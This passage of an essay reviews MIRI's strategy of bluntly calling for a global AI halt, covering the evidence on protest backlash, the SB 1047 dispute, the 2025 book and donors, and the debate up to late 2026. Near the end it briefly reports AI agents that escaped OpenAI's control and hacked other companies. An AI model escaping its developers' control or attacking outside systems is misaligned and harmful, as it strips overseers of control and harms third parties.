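The same comment section showed how bluntness can go wrong. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that anyone who believes AI companies are risking extinction should call the people who work there evil and ostracise them. Commenters were soon discussing whether Adolf Eichmann was evil. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and had pre-ordered the book, said that Nazi comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people making them, and that radicals often hurt their own causes. Several others opposed Miller's tactic, and Soares tried to steer the discussion away from it. MIRI's strategy was to state a forecast and a demand, without condemning individuals. Still, a few comments were enough to alienate Barak, the kind of listener MIRI would want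 to keep.

Experiments on protest give the fear of backlash some support. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff report three experiments on reactions to animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Extreme tactics reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. The researchers count inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. They also note that extreme tactics are good at attracting publicity.

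These experiments are weak evidence that a calm person with an alarming forecast would provoke the same reaction. MIRI does not organise protests or block roads, and the movements studied were already familiar and politically divisive. Still, some listeners might well find it inflammatory to hear that AI "will kill everyone, including their children", and the results are a reason for MIRI to test its wording on strangers.

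### Would it hurt groups that want smaller measures?

Greenblatt warned that allies might distance themselves from MIRI over the claim that AI would kill literally everyone, but the same worry applies to the demand for a shutdown. If politicians regard everyone concerned about AI as one camp, a group that wants only safety testing may have to spend its meetings explaining that it does not want to shut down the industry.

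Soares accused moderates of doing the damage instead. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that, as he described it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them his friends, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. One of the friends concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, since a slightly more diluted bill might have survived.

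Soares drew the opposite lesson from what national politicians were saying. Ted Cruz had said that regulation would put the US behind China, and JD Vance that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took this to mean that they saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He thought that proposing such a weak remedy for such a grave danger made people suspicious, because anyone who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

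Shlegeris thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and so less likely to pass. He asked which opponents would have switched to supporting it, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill surely would not have. Soares recalled predicting that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he admitted this could be hindsight. He judged the actual bill's effect on the debate to be somewhere between neutral and quite bad, while Shlegeris thought the bill would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

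Soares acknowledged that he and his friend had each taken the same events as support for what they already believed, so the veto could not settle their disagreement. They also judged the bill by different standards, because the friend wanted a law and Soares wanted politicians to understand the threat. The most direct evidence against MIRI's strategy would be a modest bill that failed because opponents tied it to the call for a shutdown, and neither of them described such a case.

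Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence, good or bad, that a movement's most radical members have on support for its moderates. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, or make them guilty by association. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change.

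Each participant read about two campaign groups. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics separately, so it could have radical aims with moderate tactics, or moderate aims with radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate aim was better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, and the radical aim was a complete end to eating animals. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins. In the radical tactics version, the group blocked traffic and doused streets and delivery trucks with animal blood, and some of its activists advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

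Radical tactics by the first group slightly increased support for the moderate group, by about a seventh of a standard deviation in both experiments. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical in comparison and identified with it more. Radical aims had no significant effect on this support in either experiment.

That distinction matters for MIRI, whose aim is radical but whose tactics are books, interviews and meetings. Its supporters therefore cannot use these experiments to argue that demanding a shutdown makes smaller requests look reasonable. The experiments also don't support the fear that such a demand hurts moderates.

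The effect on the radical group itself was much larger. In the animal rights experiment, the group's average support score fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it had radical aims, and from 3.94 to 2.99 when it used radical tactics. If this carried over to AI, demanding a shutdown would lose MIRI more public support than a polite approach could save.

This finding may not carry over to MIRI. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a helpful contrast more likely. In real politics, opponents can present the two groups as one, which the researchers say could weaken or even reverse the benefit. The participants were also members of the public judging familiar causes, while MIRI's main audience is policymakers, most of whom were new to its argument.

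*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found a less consistent pattern using fictional newspaper articles. In a British experiment with 485 participants, the articles covered a protest against a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the presence of radicals raised support for the moderates. In an American experiment with 455 participants, the articles covered opposition to fracking, and the presence of radicals lowered support for the radicals instead. Participants in that experiment who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the activists' tactics. Neither result suggests that radicals reduce support for moderates.

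Some moderates in AI policy care more about present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses, than about future catastrophe. They complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and the rest in the UK. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, the last of them two weeks after Duleba's post. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

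The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines expected present harms to have a somewhat smaller impact, but this result was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. With or without the headlines, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

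Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the idea that attention to AI risk is fixed, so that worry about extinction displaces worry about bias. They also suggest that a few alarming headlines can make the public a little more worried, which is mildly encouraging for MIRI. But the experiments measured people's beliefs just after they read headlines, and none of the participants had to decide how to vote on a bill. A legislator who has just heard MIRI ask for a worldwide shutdown might become more willing to require safety reports, or might decide that only cranks take the subject seriously.

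## What MIRI produced and how the debate stood by late 2026

In May 2024, critics could judge little except the plan, because the communications team had hardly started work. Its two new writers had just gone full time, and its main public product was a monthly newsletter. A commenter under MIRI's strategy post asked Duleba what a really good year would look like and what would count as failure. She joked that the only measure that mattered was "do we survive", then suggested others.

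### The tests Duleba set

Duleba hoped that by the end of 2024 MIRI would trust its newest staff to write on its behalf without getting important things wrong, so that work no longer had to wait for a few senior people. She wanted the team to produce good material much faster, accept more of the press requests it was turning down, join conversations about the news, and attract strong and growing engagement with a new website. Probably most important, she wanted allies to report that MIRI's materials had helped them in policy conversations.

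Failure would mean the same bottlenecks and unmet press requests, a book "stuck in a quagmire", a website nobody visited, or no output at all.

Duleba set no dates, saying that people are more likely to finish big projects if they don't announce deadlines. The commenter still found the answer useful. Outsiders could check whether the website and book appeared, but for nearly everything else they would depend on MIRI's own account.

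### A slow first year

In early 2025, Mitchell Howe wrote MIRI's recap of the communications team's year. Duleba had hired Howe and Joe Rogero as writers and Harlan Stewart as a generalist. The team missed its 2024 launch dates for the website and put it online quietly a few weeks before the recap. Howe attributed the delay mainly to the difficulty of writing the text, but also to trouble with web developers and changes of strategy partway through. Some staff thought the team had published too little.

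It is harder to judge whether MIRI got better at handling press requests. Demand for its spokespeople fell somewhat from its 2023 level, so a shorter backlog would not show that the team had become more capable. Howe highlighted three media appearances, all by Yudkowsky, although Duleba had wanted MIRI to depend on him less.

Howe also said that MIRI's staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt but had very different ideas about their audience. Senior people knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary people. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work.

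By spring 2024, around the time she published the strategy, Duleba had concluded that this split was a major obstacle to finishing anything. Rogero experimented with services for testing messages quickly. Duleba tried out her account of MIRI's argument in long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. Howe reported some success and new hypotheses that still needed testing. MIRI's staff had not settled what audiences respond to, although the May post had made confident claims about how audiences hear political speech.

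Late in 2024, Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who was already at MIRI, took over some of her duties. She had run the team for only about half a year after publishing its strategy. MIRI did not complete most of the items on her list that year, though the book was still forthcoming.

### "What is MIRI currently doing?"

Readers had noticed that MIRI was quiet, and in December 2024 one of them posted the question *What is MIRI currently doing?* on LessWrong. One commenter mentioned formal comments to regulators, which they thought were surprisingly influential in the American system, and a rumour of a book. They suggested that MIRI also regularly publish material that took less work, aimed at a fairly mainstream audience, so that people would already take MIRI seriously when the bigger works appeared.

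Stewart replied for the communications team, listing the technical governance team, reduced alignment research, some work in Washington, and "rock" projects that MIRI would announce later. He said that changing direction had taken much of the year, which was a large part of why 2024 "looked quieter, from the outside, than 2023".

Less patient readers wanted more from MIRI's end-of-year update. On the EA Forum, one complained that it contained "barely any details of things you've actually done this year" and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. On LessWrong, another had expected a list of the year's output and went through the links to compile one. A member of the communications team conceded that the update was light on details and thought it reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal. In May, the commenter who asked about success had worried that MIRI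 would still be answering "we're working on it" whenever anyone wanted to see good materials, and seven months later that was roughly its answer.

Howe's *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* (2024) best explains why the writing took so long. Howe had taught high-school English and was used to being the most careful thinker in the room. At MIRI he had to follow much stricter rules. The writers would not knowingly use a weak argument or repeat something they had only heard. They would not ask for more than they wanted in order to bargain down, or for less in the hope of getting the rest later. They also avoided crowd-pleasing lines and any phrase that might provoke partisan feelings.

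The whole team struggled to keep to these rules when writing for people who won't work through dense passages. Howe explained that these people rarely encounter writers who follow rules like MIRI's, so if MIRI wrote engagingly, they might assume it was selling something and look for a hidden motive. He admitted, "We aren't shipping enough yet," and promised more experiments in 2025, with staff writing in their own voices and taking responsibility for their own mistakes.

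Duleba's case for bluntness rested partly on her view that MIRI came across as exactly what it was. After about six months in the job, Howe feared that honest writing could look like marketing to anyone who sees a lot of marketing, a worry that undercuts this part of Duleba's case. A reader praised the team for moving slowly to protect its credibility, but moving slowly was also risky because MIRI believed there was little time left.

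### The book

MIRI published much more in 2025. In February it put a long introduction to extinction risk on its new website. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) reposted it on LessWrong in August as *The Problem*, whose six authors included Duleba. They expected the introduction to stay useful after the book came out, because the book was long and cost money.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025, with an extensive online supplement. MIRI had by then finished all three projects on Duleba's 2024 list (the website, the short book and the detailed reference) in under sixteen months. The book reached number seven on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number eight on the hardcover list.

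The book's endorsers included a retired three-star general, former White House National Security Council directors, the economist Ben Bernanke and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon also praised it, which is some evidence against the fear that MIRI's message would appeal to only one political side. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

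In 2024, Greenblatt asked MIRI to stop saying that AI would kill literally everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless wrote later that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They added that they were not exaggerating for effect.

The book tour also gave MIRI the spokesperson Duleba had been looking for. When someone asked under her post whether MIRI still planned to rely less on Yudkowsky, a reply on MIRI's behalf said "Absolutely yes." Soares was doing far more interviews and appearances than Yudkowsky, and MIRI was "actively passing the torch". This would not have reassured the critic who thought Soares might polarise people too and wanted Bensinger as the spokesperson.

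### What sympathetic critics made of it

Some of the sharpest reviews came from people close to effective altruism. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, found it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing and "marginally less condescending", but also "significantly less coherent". She thought some examples didn't quite make sense and some premises were never fully explained. Her main complaint was that the two had not changed their minds. Yudkowsky formed his views before neural networks succeeded, and he and Soares then reached the same conclusions about neural networks. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, reportedly also thought the argument needed more updating.

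Sabien answered Collier's criticism on the EA Forum, in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post. Sabien understood Yudkowsky's argument to have always centered on how capable a system was and how precisely anyone could specify its goals, not on the type of AI. On this reading, neural networks made the problem worse because engineers grow them through training and do not understand the result. Sabien accused Collier of getting basic facts about the book wrong and pointed to chapters of the supplement that discuss AI learning from human writing.

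This defence is coherent but unlikely to persuade Collier's side, because it treats the details of training as secondary, and they think those details decide whether AI is dangerous. A commenter also accused Sabien of defending a milder claim than the book's, since someone can agree that superintelligence would be very hard to make safe without believing that it would kill everyone. Sabien endorsed both claims and saw no conflict between them.

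One persistent critic in the discussion argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues get angry at people who disagree with them and try to humiliate them. The critic thought this already made for worse research and would be an even more serious problem now that MIRI had turned to advocacy. Another reader thanked Sabien for an excellent explanation and rated it at least as good as recent efforts by more senior MIRI people.

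The persistent critic also had credibility problems. The critic recalled Yudkowsky favouring symbolic AI, which works through explicit rules and logic, as late as 2015 or 2016. Someone then pointed to a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky wrote that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. In January 2026 the critic checked the old conversations and asked readers to treat the recollection as unreliable.

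On the EA Forum, a reader who was mostly convinced that AI is dangerous complained under the essay by Barnett and colleagues that the book argued the case poorly. The reader thought Yudkowsky and Soares did not need to claim that AI would have alien preferences, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. The reader had discussed the book with friends, who each found flaws and then repaired them with ideas from elsewhere. MIRI's communications team should probably worry about this complaint more than about outright opposition, because a busy official who notices the same flaws is unlikely to try to fix them.

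### Donors ask for evidence

The fundraiser, MIRI's first in six years, had a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). MIRI reported that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive over the year, and that members of Congress had told its staff the book influenced their thinking. It also said that people in government and at think tanks had called the governance team's papers useful. These reports meet the test Duleba thought most important, although they come from MIRI's own appeal for money. MIRI acknowledged that it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently, and that nobody yet knew whether the conversations would lead to action.

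The governance team had also started to work out what an international agreement would contain, a question Duleba referred to it in 2024. It had published a draft agreement but was only beginning to identify which laws and chip-monitoring methods would be needed first.

On the EA Forum, a commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation wanted the freedom to try many odd projects, each unlikely to succeed, without exhaustively justifying every one. The employee added that donors who wanted to fund a specific, known product should give MIRI less money. The commenter pointed out that other charities whose plans change, such as Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, still explained which past projects had worked and how they could tell.

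The employee then called MIRI's earlier theoretical research and the book "slam dunk" successes. The employee thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This assessment was frank, but it did not explain how MIRI knew the book had succeeded, and MIRI's appeal had been more cautious about that. A year and a half after Duleba published the strategy, MIRI was still hoping to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments work.

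The persistent critic objected that the money could otherwise go to the world's poorest people, to farmed animals or to other AI safety groups. Donors were more generous than the thread might suggest, though they fell short of the target. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 people, more than half of them new donors, gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million. An anonymous donor then added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI had wondered since 2024 whether donors would fund its new strategy, and they now had, at least for the next few years.

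### MIRI's work in 2026

For 2026, MIRI planned to produce less new content, help other people raise the alarm with their own audiences, and respond more to the news. This was a move from what Duleba called the "rock", which was now in place, to what she called "waves".

MIRI's largest wave project is a news service. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced it as an experiment in which MIRI's writers comment on AI seven days a week, covering jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for these subjects will become more willing to consider its long-term warnings. The service resembles the steady stream of lighter material that a LessWrong reader recommended in 2024. It also partly does what the harshest critic of Duleba's post wanted, which was for MIRI to talk about things people already dislike about AI. But MIRI has not adopted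 that critic's coalition politics and still openly asks for a global halt.

Soares remained the most visible spokesperson. He joined a televised-style panel debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who declared his support for a treaty banning superintelligence at the end. A clip from Soares's talk at Harvard went viral on TikTok, and a survey measured the audience's views of existential risk before and after the talk. Publishers had released the book in seven other languages by the end of June. MIRI also told its readers how to register for a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco. In 2024 Duleba had ruled out investing in protests. Advertising someone else's march is a smaller step than investing in protests, but it brings MIRI closer to them.

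MIRI's staff also addressed the objection that China would never join a worldwide halt. Rogero collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures that suggest a willingness to cooperate on AI in a memo, which MIRI updated in October. Such statements are easy to make, but they do weaken the claim that negotiation is pointless.

The LessWrong Review, in which users nominate, review and vote on older posts each year to decide which have lasting value, gave readers a formal chance to reconsider Duleba's strategy. Nobody used it to judge who had been right in the argument over her post. GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong, lists the post with 325 points, 218 comments and no reviews. Only one of the year's highest-scoring posts had more comments. Because it had no reviews, the post was not among the 196 that, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, received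 at least one review and a positive vote total. Organisational announcements often go unreviewed, so the lack of reviews was not a rejection of the strategy.

### The public debate by late 2026

In spring 2026, attacks on the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the concern that warnings of AI catastrophe could lead to violence, which critics had scarcely mentioned in 2024. One commentator quoted in Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* thought people who warn of catastrophe had to choose between playing down the risk and speaking truthfully when that might lead to violence. The commentator did not think they were to blame for the violence, but thought they would lose credibility if they pretended to have nothing to do with it. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called some of the conversation irresponsible and complained of "doomers" with a dark view of humanity. These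 remarks were about alarming rhetoric in general, and they don't show that MIRI's book or posts influenced an attacker.

Meanwhile, AI companies and their employees began to sound more like MIRI. In June, Anthropic said it favoured being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced systems so that society and alignment research could catch up. This is close to the off-switch that Duleba had requested as an interim measure. MIRI welcomed the statement and urged readers to ask their representatives to go further and pursue an international halt.

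In September the engineer Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Coxon accused the AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Around 1,337 people at the major Western labs also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their request for a way to control the pace is closer to Duleba's call for an off-switch than to her call for a shutdown.

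A week after news of Coxon's resignation, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) looked back on the year since the book came out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They focused on AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's control over the summer and hacked other companies. MIRI later announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun", citing such incidents, Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* also credited Coxon's resignation with bringing AI risk to public attention. MIRI's years of warnings may have prepared people to take these events seriously, but the events themselves are an equally good explanation for the increased attention.

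In late September, the Center for AI Safety reported that the US and China had begun a dialogue about AI. Two weeks later, it reported that six AI companies had signed an accord with the White House.
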